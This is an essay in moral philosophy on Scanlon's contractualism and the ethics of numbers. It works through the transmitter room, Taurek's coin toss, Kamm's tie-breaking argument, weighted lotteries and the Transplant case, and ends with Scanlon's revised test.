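Scanlon (1982), in *Contractualism and utilitarianism*, rejected the veil of ignorance because it turns a question about what we can justify to everyone into one about a single chooser's self-interest. In his contractualism, people know who they are and what they stand to lose, and each seeks principles that nobody with the same aim could reasonably reject. The young man in Transplant therefore knows that the surgeon would cut him open.

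### How the test works

In 1982 Scanlon defined a wrong act as one forbidden by any system of rules that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced general agreement". *What We Owe to Each Other*, his 1998 book developing the theory, keeps this formula almost unchanged. "Informed" excludes agreement based on superstition or false beliefs about an act's effects. "Unforced" excludes threats and deals that people accept only because they cannot hold out for better terms. Scanlon asked what people could reject rather than what they could accept because unusually self-sacrificing people might accept a rule that makes their own lives miserable for everyone else's sake. But they could also reasonably reject it, which is enough to put the rule in doubt.

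The hardest word in the formula is "reasonably". Scanlon thought it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you if every alternative would burden somebody else much more. This suggests a procedure, which Suikkanen, in *Contractualism*, reconstructs from the 1998 book:

1. State the principles that could govern the act in question, for example one that permits it and one that forbids it.
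2. Work out how each person's life would go if people generally followed each principle.
3. For each principle, find the strongest objection that any single person could make to it.
4. Compare these objections in pairs. Reject a principle if the strongest objection to it is stronger than the strongest objection to an alternative.

Scanlon's test compares the strongest objection that any one person has to each principle, and the principle with the weakest such objection survives. Suikkanen illustrates this with an act that mildly amuses the person who does it and does the victim trivial harm, but seriously harms anyone who suffers it repeatedly. If a principle permits such acts, some people will suffer them repeatedly, and they can object to all the harm they will suffer over the years. If a principle forbids them, people can object only to losing a little amusement, so the prohibition survives.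 Scanlon thus lets harms to one person be added together, but not harms to different people.

The strongest objection usually comes from whoever would fare worst, but an objection's force also depends on how much better the person making it would do under the alternative. People can also object to things other than lost welfare, such as having no control over what happens to their bodies or being unable to rely on others' assurances. Scanlon offered no formula for weighing such objections. He conceded in 1982 that critics might accuse him of failing to explain the idea of reasonable rejection, and replied that he was only trying to describe it clearly. The fourth step therefore depends on judgement, although less is needed when everyone involved stands to lose their life.

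### What nobody may say

Scanlon does not let the young man object that a principle permitting the surgeon to operate is wrong, because that objection is circular. The operation is wrong only if principles that no one could reasonably reject forbid it, and we use the test to identify those principles. The young man has to object instead to what the permission would do to him, which is let other people kill him and take control of his body.

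Critics have used this restriction to argue that the test is redundant, since we could use it only if we already knew what was wrong, and then we would not need it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism answers with the example of a principle that distributes burdens by race. Someone burdened by this principle cannot object to the size of her burden, since a random draw would have imposed the same burden on somebody else. She can object that the principle treats her race as a reason for giving her less. This complaint describes how the principle treats her, and whether the principle is wrong overall still depends on how her complaint compares with other people's. The reply works, but the distinction is a fine one, because "It disrespects me" is already close to a moral verdict. Contractualists who use such complaints freely will find it hard to show that the test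 helps determine what is wrong.

People may also appeal to what they are entitled to under principles we are not currently testing. For example, when we test a principle about sharing drugs, a patient can appeal to the fact that they own a drug, as long as we hold the rules of ownership fixed. We can also test those rules while holding others fixed.

Under Scanlon's test, people may object to a principle only on their own behalf, not for a group. One of five patients can object that he will die, but not that four others will die too, because their deaths do not happen to him. He may mention his grief for them, but that is usually a weaker complaint than theirs. He also cannot object that five deaths make the world worse than one does, since Scanlon excludes appeals to the value of an outcome apart from how it affects any particular person. Scanlon sets these limits because he wants to be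 able to justify a principle to each person who has to live with it.

### The transmitter room

Scanlon's best-known example shows why one might want such limits. Bertram (2006) quotes it from the 1998 book in *Philosophers and the World Cup*. Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room with a piece of electrical equipment lying on his arm. It has crushed his hand and keeps giving him agonising shocks. We can free him only by taking the station off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match, which has a large audience and another hour to run. Waiting until the match ends would not make his injury worse.

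A utilitarian who simply adds up pleasures and pains should leave Jones where he is if enough people are watching. On Scanlon's test, Jones has the strongest objection to waiting, because he would suffer shocks for up to an hour. The strongest objection to rescuing him now comes from a devoted fan who would miss fifteen minutes of football. Jones's objection is far stronger, and it would remain so if another billion people tuned in, because none of them would lose more than the fan. Suikkanen (2004) argues in *What We Owe to Many* that no one experiences the viewers' joy added together, so nobody could tell Jones how terrible it would be to lose it.

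Writing at least half-jokingly during the 2006 tournament, Bertram could imagine some Harvard philosophers turning off the transmitter, but thought the example failed as an appeal to common moral convictions. The British philosopher Derek Parfit raised a more serious difficulty, arguing that contractualism and rule consequentialism can give the same verdicts. Many rule consequentialists would also rescue Jones, since the rules with the best results may well tell us to help people in agony. If so, the case does not favour Scanlon's theory. Contractualists can answer that Jones's rescue should not depend on which rules happen to have the best results.

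Suikkanen thinks the example also shows how contractualism produces constraints. But it supports only a limit on aggregation, because nobody is proposing to harm Jones for the viewers' benefit. The equipment has already fallen on him, and we are just deciding whether to help.

Politika's *Rightness as Justifiability*, an overview of Scanlon's theory, pairs the Jones case with a second one. You are out sailing when the tide begins to cover two small islands. There is one person on one island and two on the other, and you can reach only one island in time. Most people would save the two, and utilitarians can easily explain why. Contractualists have to justify saving the two without relying on reasoning that would also justify leaving Jones in the transmitter room.

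Contractualists seem at first unable to explain the duty to save the greater number. In the Rescue case, a single dose of a drug can save either one patient or five others. The strongest objection to giving it to the five is that the one would die, and the strongest objection to giving it to the one is that a particular member of the five would die. These objections are equally strong, and would still be if there were five thousand patients instead of five. In 1982 Scanlon noticed that his test compared only individual gains and losses, but he left the question of how numbers could matter for another time. John Taurek had already argued that numbers do not matter.

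### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took the Rescue case from Foot and supposed that the patient who needs the whole dose is David, someone the drug's owner knows and likes. Taurek thought the owner may give it to David, and expected many readers to agree. He argued that, if so, the owner never had a duty to save the five. An army doctor with a supply meant for five soldiers would still have a duty to treat them even if he would rather save a foreign friend. If five deaths were so much worse than one that an impartial person had to prevent them, liking David should not cancel the duty either.

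This argument persuades only people who would save David, and even they can reply that morality gives us some freedom to favour our friends, but that we owe it to strangers to save as many as we can when no friend is involved. Taurek found this hard to believe, because it makes the duty to the five seem very weak.

Taurek next supposes that David owns the drug. He imagines us telling David to give it up because it would be far worse for five people to die, and David asking, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but for David it would be worse to die himself. Taurek concludes that David may keep his drug without wronging anyone. He then adds the premise that what a person may choose for his own sake, somebody else may choose for him. So a third party who owns the drug may also save David.

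Most of us think that a person may keep his own arm even if losing it would save a stranger's life. From this and the added premise, Taurek drew the startling conclusion that a bystander may save one stranger's arm and let another stranger die. In *Innumerate ethics*, Parfit (1978) set out this argument and asked whether the bystander's case could differ from the arm owner's. One obvious candidate for a difference is that the owner would have to sacrifice his own arm, while the bystander sacrifices nothing. Scanlon's test also goes against Taurek here, because the stranger who would die has a stronger objection than the one who would lose an arm.

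Contractualists have more trouble with Taurek's claim that losses to different people do not add up. If a fire threatened five objects in one room and one equally valuable object in another, Taurek would save the five, because together they are worth five times as much to him. He refused to think of people in that way. He thought a person's death matters because of what that person loses, and five deaths do not add up "to anyone's experiencing a loss five times greater". Likewise, no number of minor headaches adds up to anyone's having a migraine.

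A common reply is that we rank disasters by how many people they kill, even when we are in no danger. Spiegel (2025), in *The Possibility of a General Theory of Normativity*, discusses two defenders of this reply, Annette Dufner and Bettina Schöne-Seifert, who think we can judge an earthquake with few casualties less severe than a famine with many deaths. Spiegel objects that they never explain how such rankings arise or why we should use them to decide whom to help. But Spiegel also observes that Taurek, who distrusts ordinary intuitions about numbers, relies on a less common intuition about the primacy of the individual. In any case, contractualists cannot simply adopt Dufner and Schöne-Seifert's reply, because the badness of a famine as a whole is nobody's personal objection.

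Taurek suggested that someone with no special concern for any of the six patients could toss a coin to decide whether the five or the one should get the drug, which would give each person an even chance of living. He said he would do the same with fifty people on one side. Bradley thinks this reflects an "Equal Greatest Chance" principle, on which we should give everyone the highest chance of survival that all can have equally. With two groups and a drug for only one of them, that chance is always a half. Doggett (2014), in *What Would Taurek Do?*, collects passages in which other philosophers describe Taurek as saying that we must or should toss the coin. Taurek himself said, more tentatively, that he was inclined to toss it.

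On average, the coin toss saves only three of the six people. But a rescuer who accepts this is not obviously inconsistent, as Otsuka shows in *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number* with a case about three dying patients, A, B and C. You have enough of a drug to save any one of them, and you are about to save A when you find a herb that makes the drug strong enough for two. Even someone who thinks numbers do not count should now save two people, because saving B as well as A is better for B and worse for nobody. You could equally well save B and C. Now suppose A can no longer be treated together with anyone else. You can either save B and C together or save just one person.

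Otsuka thinks a follower of Taurek can deny that you now have to save B and C. That duty may seem to follow because, usually, if we have to do one of several things and only one remains possible, we have to do that one. For example, someone who must either pay off a credit card or pay interest has to pay the interest if he cannot clear the balance. The follower can reply that saving A alone was wrong only because you could have saved A and somebody else, and you no longer can. Otsuka's own argument against the follower's view depends on injuries of different sizes, so it does not apply when everyone will die without help.

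### Breaking the tie

The best-known contractualist answer to Taurek comes from Frances Kamm, and Scanlon adopted it in 1998. It is meant to show that someone in the larger group has their own objection to the coin toss. Suikkanen explains the argument with two sinking boats, one carrying A and the other carrying B and C. You can reach only one of them.

1. If C were not there, A's claim to rescue and B's would be equally strong. They would balance, and you could properly toss a coin.
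2. C is there, and stands to lose as much as A or B.
3. If you toss a coin anyway, you do exactly what you would have done if C had been absent.
4. C can reasonably reject a principle that gives the saving of C's life no weight in deciding what you should do.
5. So C's claim has to make a difference, and as A's and B's claims already balance, the difference it makes is to break the tie. You should go to the second boat.

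If the second boat holds five people, one of them balances A, and each of the other four can make C's complaint. Each objects to being ignored and speaks only for himself or herself, so nobody has to say that the group would lose more than A.

In *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, Otsuka (2000) objects that this argument relies on the claim of a group after all. Without B in the second boat, C's claim would only tie with A's, and without C, B's claim would do the same. A loses only when B and C are both there, so their combined claims seem to defeat A's. Scanlon's rules don't allow B and C to combine their claims.

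Suikkanen thinks that Otsuka has misread the argument. As Suikkanen reads it, A's claim and B's claim neutralise each other, which leaves only C's. You set out to save C, and B survives as well because he is in the same boat. If A had been in C's boat instead, A would have survived. This seems to avoid adding claims together, but it raises the question of why A's claim should be used up once we have set it against B's. We could compare A with B and find a tie, then compare A with C and find another, in which case A's claim loses to neither.

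The transmitter room case makes this harder to answer. In it, Scanlon compares Jones's pain with each viewer's disappointment in turn, and Jones's claim is as strong against the billionth viewer as against the first. If Jones can use his claim repeatedly, A should be able to as well. In *Aggregation and two moral methods*, Kamm (2005) replies to Otsuka partly by examining the different ideas of pairwise comparison in these arguments. Defenders of tie-breaking need a version in which equal claims cancel each other, but a much stronger claim keeps its full force however many weaker claims oppose it. This view is coherent, but it goes beyond the four steps of Scanlon's original test.

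Otsuka is therefore right that the verdict depends on more than one person's claim at a time, but he has not shown that Kamm and Scanlon add up harms in the way utilitarians do. To cancel equal claims, we need only match each person in one boat with a person in the other and see whether anyone is left over, just as we can find out whether there are more guests than chairs by asking everyone to sit down. This does not require us to believe that two deaths together are twice as great a loss as one.

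The third and fourth steps face a different challenge, because a follower of Taurek can deny that the coin toss ignores C. You would have gone straight to C if A's boat had been empty, and you would have tossed a coin between A and C if B had been absent. In the actual case, C has the same even chance as everyone else. C's claim therefore counts for as much as B's, except that it can't improve the odds of a boat that already has somebody in it. Kamm and Scanlon have to show that equal respect requires C's claim to improve those odds, and the complaint that C is ignored partly assumes this.

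### Lotteries weighted by numbers

Even if each extra person must make a difference, it does not follow that each must settle the matter. A weighted lottery lets every additional passenger improve a boat's chance of rescue without making rescue certain. With one person in one boat and five in another, we would draw one of six names from a hat and save everyone in that person's boat. The five would have a 5/6 chance of being saved, and the one would have a 1/6 chance. The philosopher Jens Timmermann proposed a procedure like this. In Suikkanen's description, a wheel of fortune has one slot for each person, and you must save whoever wins along with anyone else in the same boat.

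| Rule for one against five | Chance for the one | Chance for each of the five | Average number saved | Highest risk of death for anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the five | 0 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Save the one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Toss a coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1/2 |
| Hold a weighted lottery | 1/6 | 5/6 | 4 1/3 | 5/6 |

Saunders (2009), in *A defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases*, supports such lotteries on grounds of fairness and Pareto-optimality. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if we could not make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. One way to combine the two ideas is to give each of the six people an equal 1/6 chance of winning. If one of the five wins, it would be pointless to leave the other four behind, because saving them takes nothing from anybody. Each of the five therefore has a 5/6 chance of living, although everyone had the same chance of being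 drawn. Reich, in *On Giving a Chance to Minorities*, also defends saving one person instead of five if a weighted lottery selects the one.

As the larger group grows, the weighted lottery becomes more likely to save it. With fifty people in one boat and one in the other, the lone passenger's chance falls to 1/51, or about 2 per cent. The lottery saves about 49 people on average, a clear advantage over Taurek's coin toss, which saves 25.5. But the lottery will sometimes pick the one, and then the rescuer has to row past fifty drowning people. Suikkanen thinks it plain that we must save the larger group, so he rejects both the lottery and the coin toss. Scanlon replied that once the tie-breaking argument has given each person's claim its due, there is no reason left to hold a draw. That is fair if the argument succeeds, but defenders of the lottery doubt that it does.

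Scanlon's test does not favour the weighted lottery either. If people's objections depend on their chances before the draw, which is a disputed idea, the strongest objection to saving the five is the one person's certain death. The strongest objection to a weighted lottery is that person's 5/6 risk of dying, and the strongest objection to a coin toss is only a 1/2 risk, so the test favours the coin toss. Suikkanen considers this a more damaging problem for tie-breaking than Otsuka's complaint about groups. If objections depend instead on what finally happens to people, all four rules in the table are tied, because someone dies under each. To choose the weighted lottery, we would have to add a principle about fair chances, just as Kamm and Scanlon add one about breaking ties.

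In *Justifiability to each person*, Parfit (2003) saw the threat of equal chances as a reason to revise contractualism. If a ban on group objections means that fewer people survive, contractualists could drop the ban and let the five object together. That would produce a duty to save them, but it would also let the surgeon's five patients object together. Suikkanen prefers to keep the ban and rethink what it is to wrong someone. A storm can leave a person as badly off as a callous rescuer can, but the rescuer also shows disrespect. This helps explain why people resent being ignored, but it doesn't settle whether a rescuer who tosses a coin has ignored anyone.

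A contractualist can therefore defend a duty to save the greater number, provided that equal claims cancel each other and that any claim left over decides the matter. These assumptions are not part of Scanlon's original test, and a follower of Taurek can reject them without contradiction. But they are modest, and they match what nearly everyone thinks a rescuer should do. They also give the same weight to the claims of people in the smaller group. The one patient's claim to the drug is as strong as that of each of the five, and he goes without it only because his claim cancels one of theirs and leaves four. The surgeon could use this reasoning only if the young man's claim not to be killed were no stronger than a dying patient's claim to be saved.

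## Whether Scanlon's test permits the transplant killing

The surgeon in Transplant can try the same argument as a rescuer who saves the larger group. If the young man's claim cancels one patient's equal claim and the remaining claims decide the matter, the other four patients' claims seem to justify killing him.

### From a tie to a killing

The argument has six steps.

1. If surgeons may kill in such cases, the young man will die, and he can object to the permission on that ground.
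2. If surgeons may not kill, each of the five patients will die, and each can object to the prohibition on that ground.
3. Everyone stands to lose a life, so the young man's objection ties with that of any one patient.
4. When equal objections tie, each extra person on one side must make a difference, and that difference breaks the tie.
5. There are four extra people on the patients' side.
6. So the patients can reasonably reject the prohibition, and the young man cannot reasonably reject the permission.

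If each patient can reasonably reject any principle that lets the surgeon refuse, then the killing is required, not merely permitted, and contractualists have to give the same instruction as act utilitarians. This conclusion follows without assuming that five deaths make up one larger loss. That is awkward for contractualists who adopted the tie-breaking argument because it seemed to let numbers count without aggregation.

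Suikkanen supplies the first three steps when he discusses Thomson's 1976 version of the case, in which a surgeon named David has five patients who need a heart, a liver, a stomach, a spleen and a spinal cord. He finds the strongest objection to killing no more serious than the strongest objection to doing nothing, so Scanlon's test seems unable to explain why David should do nothing. Suikkanen stops at that tie, but his account of the test includes a rule for ties, which is to prefer the principle to which the fewest people can make the most serious objection. Only one person can make that objection to a principle permitting the killing, while five can make it to a principle prohibiting it, so the rule favours permission and completes the argument.

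Jeffrey Brand-Ballard, in a 2004 article in *Ethics*, and Robert Shaver saw a similar threat in the cases behind the paradox of deontology, where killing one person is the only way to prevent several killings. The objections on the two sides match more closely there than in Transplant, because the people who would be saved can object to being killed as well as to dying.

Several writers had suggested that contractualism could ground constraints. Brand-Ballard thought this interesting only if contractualists could support stronger constraints than indirect consequentialists can, and he argued that they cannot. Indirect consequentialists, such as rule utilitarians, can forbid the surgeon to kill, but only as firmly as the ban's good results justify. In Brand-Ballard's view, contractualists can do no better, because both theories define right action by what happens to the people affected, and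 a killing that I commit may be as bad for its victim as one that I fail to prevent.

Contractualists can resist by denying that the objections are equally strong, or by denying that the greater number of people may break the tie in this case. Either way, they can't assume that it is wrong for the surgeon to kill, since that is what they have to explain. Most would also like to let the bystander turn the trolley in Switch, although the workman on the side track can object to dying as strongly as the young man can.

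### A life on call

The young man could object that he would lose more than his life. If surgeons may take organs from healthy people, then somebody else decides when his body will be used for those who need it. Scanlon's test allows this complaint, since people may object to losing control over their bodies as well as to losing welfare. The patients have no control over their failing organs either, but the prohibition does not give anyone else control over their bodies.

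The young man and each patient have equally strong objections to dying, but the young man also objects to being on call. If that second objection has any strength, his combined objection is stronger than any single patient's. There is then no tie to break, and on Scanlon's original test the number of patients makes no difference.

That is a large conclusion to draw from C, which might be tiny. If there were no C and organ failure hurt slightly more than a lethal injection, the same reasoning would favor the patients, yet hardly anyone thinks a slight difference in pain could settle whether to kill a man. So C has to be serious, and contractualists have to explain why without relying on the young man's right not to be killed.

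Critics doubt that they can. Suikkanen quotes the philosopher Brad Hooker's complaint that contractualists may build moral distinctions into the agreement and then present them as its results. Suppose we listen only to people who already believe that killing is worse than letting die. None of them will object to a principle based on that belief, but we will have assumed the distinction instead of explaining it. Thomson objected in 1990 that contractualists get the explanation backwards, since we would agree to forbid such conduct because it is obviously wrong. Scanlon's rule against citing an act's wrongness avoids this direct circularity, though Suikkanen allows that a contractualist explanation could still be circular in another way.

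In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a 2025 New York University colloquium, Scanlon accepts a similar limit. He thinks it would defeat his purpose to defend a principle that lets people keep their organs by appealing to their right to them. People who need organs could ask why they should respect that right, and he wants contractualism to provide the answer. He adds that when saving a life would violate someone's right, the reason to save it is obvious, but the reason to respect the right is much less clear.

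The complaint about being on call can meet this standard. Other people would decide when the young man dies, and his refusal would count for nothing. These are facts about his life, not moral judgements, and he could dislike them whatever he believed about rights. The patients will answer that they would much rather be on call than dead, and most people would probably agree. This shows that C is smaller than L, but not that C is trivial. People give up real benefits to keep control over their bodies, as when they refuse treatment that would do them good.

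The complaint's implications for Switch are less clear. If people can object to having their *lives* on call, the workman can object, because he dies when the bystander decides that five others need the main track cleared. If they can object only to having their *bodies* on call, he has no complaint, since the five would be just as safe if he were not there. The narrower complaint permits Switch but counts against turning the trolley in Loop. It also does not protect the patient in Foot's hospital whom the fumes would kill, because nobody there has a use for his body.

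### Fear of doctors

According to Parfit's anxiety and mistrust argument, everyone has a reason to reject a principle that permits doctors to kill patients for their organs, because under it each of us would have to enter hospital knowing that our own doctor might kill us. Even people who will one day need a transplant have this reason.

Scanlon's 2025 paper supports this argument with an idea he takes from John Stuart Mill. Scanlon thinks we have strong reason to want security, meaning justified confidence that others will not treat us in certain ways. We get it from knowing that other people accept principles against treating us in those ways. He also discusses a case of Parfit's in which Grey could give an organ to White. Grey would lose a few years of life and White would gain many more, yet most of us think Grey may keep the organ. Scanlon does not discuss killing someone for organs.

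Scanlon defends this verdict by pointing out that each of us might be in either position. If people had to give up an organ whenever somebody else would benefit more, White could not count on keeping the one he received, because a third person might have still more to gain. The power to demand organs is therefore worth less than it seems. Scanlon compares this to Kant's example of the lying promise. Someone who wants to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it can't sensibly want everyone to be free to do the same, because then nobody would believe the promise.

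This is less effective in Transplant. A patient who receives the young man's heart becomes a healthy person whom a surgeon might later kill to save the next five patients. But the patient is still much better off with the heart, because being killed later is only a risk, while without the heart he is certain to die. If Harris is right about the survival lottery, such a scheme could give everyone a better chance of a long life.

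Another of Scanlon's arguments about Grey applies more directly to the young man. One person might sensibly choose to have a right to demand organs, accepting that others could demand hers, while another might sensibly give up that right to keep his own organs. People who reject a principle choose for everyone, so a person who would gladly join the scheme must also consider that others have reason to make their own choice. This would allow a voluntary lottery while protecting a young man who had declined to join. The dying patients may still think that his interest in choosing matters less than their lives.

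Rule consequentialists also forbid the operation, because a public permission would frighten people. Scanlon sees two differences between his view and theirs: he considers individuals' reasons instead of amounts of good, and he does not treat principles as an indirect way to get results that single acts could also produce. No surgeon can give us security by sparing one patient, because our security depends on what surgeons in general are prepared to do. An exception for secret killings would weaken that security even if every killing stayed secret. Scanlon concludes that contractualism does not collapse into judging each act by its effects. But rule consequentialists can make the same objection to the exception, because they can count the fear that a known permission would cause.

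Suikkanen, in *Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism and Scanlon's Contractualism*, distinguishes the structural differences between rule consequentialism and contractualism from the more superficial differences between Hooker's and Scanlon's versions of them. One structural difference makes Parfit's argument weaker for contractualists. Suppose ten million people would feel anxious about their doctors. Rule consequentialists can add up this anxiety and weigh it against the four lives the operation saves on balance. On Scanlon's original test, each person can complain only of their own anxiety, which is a far weaker objection than a patient's objection to dying.

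Parfit's argument is stronger if fear keeps people away from hospitals and some of them die, because they can then object to allowing the killing as strongly as the patients who need organs can object to forbidding it. But if the larger number decides between equally strong objections, the killing is forbidden only when mistrust would cause more deaths than the transplants would prevent. Utilitarians make the same calculation, so the argument supports no stronger a ban than indirect consequentialists can offer, as Brand-Ballard claimed.

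This reasoning is not circular as long as the anxiety is simply a psychological fact. But if killing for organs made everyone safer, people would have more reason to fear a ban on it than to fear the doctors. We might reply that it is worse to die by a doctor's betrayal than from a disease. However, the killing is a betrayal only if the doctor owed us something better, which contractualists have yet to show.

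The argument is compatible with turning the trolley in Switch, since runaway trolleys are rare and a person near a track is more likely to be one of the five than the one. For the same reasons, it provides no objection to pushing the man in Footbridge. It also does not explain why a stranger on an island without doctors may not kill a healthy castaway for organs.

### Three hospital cases

*Intention and Permissibility* is an exchange between Scanlon and Dancy about whether an agent's intentions can make an act wrong. Scanlon's half describes three hospital cases, with five people in Room B and one in Room A, and then considers the problem outside a hospital.

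| Case | What the one person needs | What the agent would do to the one | What would save the five | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Shortage | All of the available drug | Withhold the drug | The drug | Permissible |
| Transplant | Nothing, as he is in for a check-up | Give a lethal injection | His organs | Wrong |
| Drug/Transplant | The available drug | Withhold the drug | His organs | Wrong |
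| Rescue/Transplant | Medicine from a stalled car | Drive past the car | His organs | Wrong |

In Drug/Transplant, the doctor withholds a drug from the person in Room A and lets the illness take its course, just as in Drug Shortage. If this is letting die in one case, it is letting die in both. We could still call it killing in Drug/Transplant, but Scanlon points out that we would then be calling it killing because we think it wrong, so we could no longer explain why it is wrong by saying that it is killing.

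The Rescue/Transplant case shows that the verdict does not depend on the special duties of doctors. A driver hears over the radio that a car carrying urgent medicine has stalled nearby. He could easily restart it, but if the person waiting for the medicine dies, five other people will get the organs they need. Scanlon thinks the driver may not leave the car stalled in order to save the five. Savulescu's complaint that we condemn the surgeon because of the hospital setting does not apply to this case.

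These cases create a further problem for contractualists who accept the tie-breaking argument. In Drug/Transplant, all six people need help. If equal claims cancel, the doctor should let the one patient die so that his organs can save the other five, just as he should let one patient die in Drug Shortage so that the drug can save the others. A prohibition on killing would not rule this out, because the doctor kills no one.

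Scanlon thinks that withholding the drug in Drug/Transplant is wrong because the doctor has no adequate justification for it, not because he intends the patient to die. The doctor has a duty to treat the patient. This duty has exceptions, including one for when five others need the same drug, but there is no exception for when other people could use the patient's organs. In Scanlon's view, the doctor's intention reflects a fault in his reasoning, since he mistakenly believes that he has an adequate justification.

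To decide such cases, Scanlon starts with a general prohibition or requirement and asks which exceptions it must include so that nobody could reasonably reject it. He does not weigh a duty to aid against a stricter duty not to harm. For example, people could reasonably reject a rule that lets us break promises whenever we like, because it would make promises useless, but they could also reject a rule that makes us keep them at any cost. In Transplant, the question is whether the patients could reasonably reject a ban on killing that has no exception for saving five people with one person's organs.

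Scanlon thinks they could only if they had a claim to the benefits of the young man's death. People sometimes have such a claim. If you attack me, injuring you benefits me by stopping you from invading my body, and recognising my claim to that benefit takes very little from your status. But if the patients had a claim to the young man's organs, our bodies would be resources to which everyone had the same claim from the start. Scanlon believes instead that each person has a special claim to his or her own body, and that no one could reasonably reject this idea. He admits he does not have a full defence of it.

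The missing defence matters because the patients could reject the idea for the same reason they reject the ban: they will die if surgeons respect it. If Scanlon answers that the organs do not belong to them, he assumes much of what he must explain. If he answers that we all have strong reasons to want control over our own bodies, he relies on the young man's complaint about being on call and must show that it is strong enough. We can use his account of exceptions to decide where that complaint applies, but not as a substitute for it.

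Bombing in war raises a similar difficulty. Suikkanen compares a pilot who bombs a munitions plant, knowing that the blast will also kill children in the school next door, with one who bombs the school to terrorise the population. He supposes that the two raids shorten the war equally and kill the same children, so that everyone has the same objections to both. According to Scanlon, the permission to use deadly force in war covers only the first raid, because the plant is a military objective and the children are not. But we can still ask why a person the second raid would save could not reasonably reject so narrow a permission.

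Scanlon tentatively suggests a general constraint that we may not justify an exception to the ban on killing by what others would gain from the victim's death or injury, at least if the victim does not consent and is not an attacker. This forbids Transplant and permits Switch, because the five workmen gain from the trolley's leaving their track and not from its hitting the other man. In Loop they do gain from its hitting him, but Scanlon thinks that the bystander may turn the trolley there too, and concedes that the right constraint may have to be weaker and more complicated. He could instead give up his judgement about Loop, which is less stable than the others. The hospital gas is a harder case, because the patients who need the gas gain nothing from the death next door, so the constraint does not rule out making it.

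### Duties owed to particular people

In a 2020 article on contractualism and the paradox of deontology, Victor Mardellat replied that Brand-Ballard and Shaver had overlooked that contractualism is relational, meaning that we owe our duties to particular people and wrong those people when we fail in them. Mardellat argued that this rules out the tie-breaking argument when we could prevent several killings only by committing one ourselves. The article also offered a contractualist explanation of why our duty not to harm people is stricter than our duty to help people threatened by something else.

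One way this might work is to compare what each person wants from the agent. In Drug Shortage, all six patients want the doctor to give them the drug. Their claims are of the same kind, so one can cancel another. In Transplant, the five want the surgeon to help them, while the young man wants the surgeon to leave him alone. These claims differ in kind, so they do not cancel, and there is no tie for the remaining patients to break. And where five murderers threaten five people, an agent who refuses to kill a sixth person to save them does not wrong the five, although the murderers do. Steuwer likewise thinks that taking each person's point of view separately requires considering the moral relations between people.

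This answers Brand-Ballard's complaint that contractualists consider only what happens to people, since it also matters who does it to them. But we need a reason why the claim not to be harmed is stricter than the claim to be helped when the loss is the same. We can start from what it would be like to live under each duty. Other people can respect my claim not to be harmed just by leaving me alone, but if I had a claim to be helped by any means necessary, everyone else would be at my disposal and I would be at theirs. This is a better explanation than saying that nobody's claim to help includes a claim to have someone else killed, which would be circular. It repeats the young man's complaint about being on call, but the relational account adds a reason why that complaint does not have to get stronger as the number of patients increases.

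The account has a drawback in Switch, where it forbids the bystander to turn the trolley. The workman on the side track wants the bystander not to harm him, the five want help, and the duty not to harm is stricter. Foot's driver may still turn the trolley, because he will harm somebody whichever way he steers. To let the bystander turn it too, contractualists would have to explain why redirecting a threat does not breach the stricter duty, or why people have less reason to object to harm done this way.

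Drug/Transplant raises the opposite problem. All six patients want the doctor's help, so a stricter duty not to harm does not protect the one in Room A. Contractualists still need Scanlon's point that the five have no claim to benefit from his death. Mardellat also recognised that this defence of constraints might bring contractualism objectionably close to absolutism. If the patients' claims can never cancel the young man's, then five million patients have no stronger case than five.

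### Scanlon's revised test

Scanlon now thinks he may have made a mistake both in developing a specific theory from the idea of justifiability to others and in calling it "contractualism". The name suggests that morality depends on an agreement, whereas he thinks it depends on the reasons people have for accepting or rejecting principles. He still holds that only individuals, with reasons of their own, can reject a principle, but he gives up the one-against-one comparison that made his original test hard to reconcile with saving the greater number. He used to think this comparison conflicted only with common sense. He now thinks it conflicts with contractualism itself, because a person who considers only one opposing reason is not taking everyone's reasons into account.

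Scanlon also accepts Otsuka's criticism of his tie-breaking argument. An extra person on a rock who complains that his presence makes no difference is pointing out a fault in comparing people one at a time, not adding a new personal reason for rejecting a principle. Scanlon replaces the argument with one about the reasons that a single person has to consider.

Suppose that one stranger is on a rock, five are on another, and the tide is rising. To reasonably reject a principle that lets a rescuer save the five, the lone stranger has to consider that each of them wants to live as well. Scanlon compares him to a father deciding whether to keep working on a paper or go home. The father's wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to hear her music practice, and together these may give him enough reason to go home. Similarly, the five strangers' reasons to live add up against rejecting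 the principle. One of them balances the lone stranger's own reason to live, and the other four still count against rejection.

To show that the rescuer must save the larger group, Scanlon imagines W, X, Y and Z on one rock and A, B and C on another. W wants to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save the three. W cannot add the others' reasons to his own, because he may object only for himself. But if he rejects the principle, X, Y and Z live too, and their reasons counterbalance those of A, B and C. That leaves nothing to outweigh W's own reason to live. The same is true of X, Y and Z, so each of the four can reject the principle.

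If we treat being killed for one's organs as equivalent to dying for lack of one, the new test permits killing the young man. He has to consider all five patients' reasons, and after one counterbalances his own, four remain. Any of the patients can also reject the prohibition on killing him, because the other four together have more than enough reason to counterbalance the young man's. The surgeon no longer needs a separate argument about ties.

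The young man's complaint about being on call also has to be stronger. On the old test, L + C was stronger than any single L, so even a small C protected him. Now L + C is compared with the complaints of all five patients together. If reasons added up like weights, C would have to equal at least four lives. Scanlon denies that they add up so simply, and his new argument applies only when everyone has the same amount at stake. For other cases, he says, we need to know how many lesser burdens counterbalance a greater one, such as how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance a death. He has no general account of this. In Transplant, we would need to know how many deaths from disease counterbalance one killing for organs, and any finite answer would set a threshold for the constraint.

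His other revisions concern small harms. He had explained why polluting is wrong partly by adding up what each victim suffers from many polluters. He now thinks most such acts are wrong because they break an established practice that protects everyone, and that where no such practice exists, we should help to start one. The ban on killing does not depend on an established practice, since we have reason to object to being killed whatever rules other people accept.

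Scanlon has also changed his argument for rescuing Jones from the transmitter room. He previously refused to add up the viewers' reasons at all. He now argues that reasons add up only when they are relevant to the decision, and that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant when somebody is in agony.

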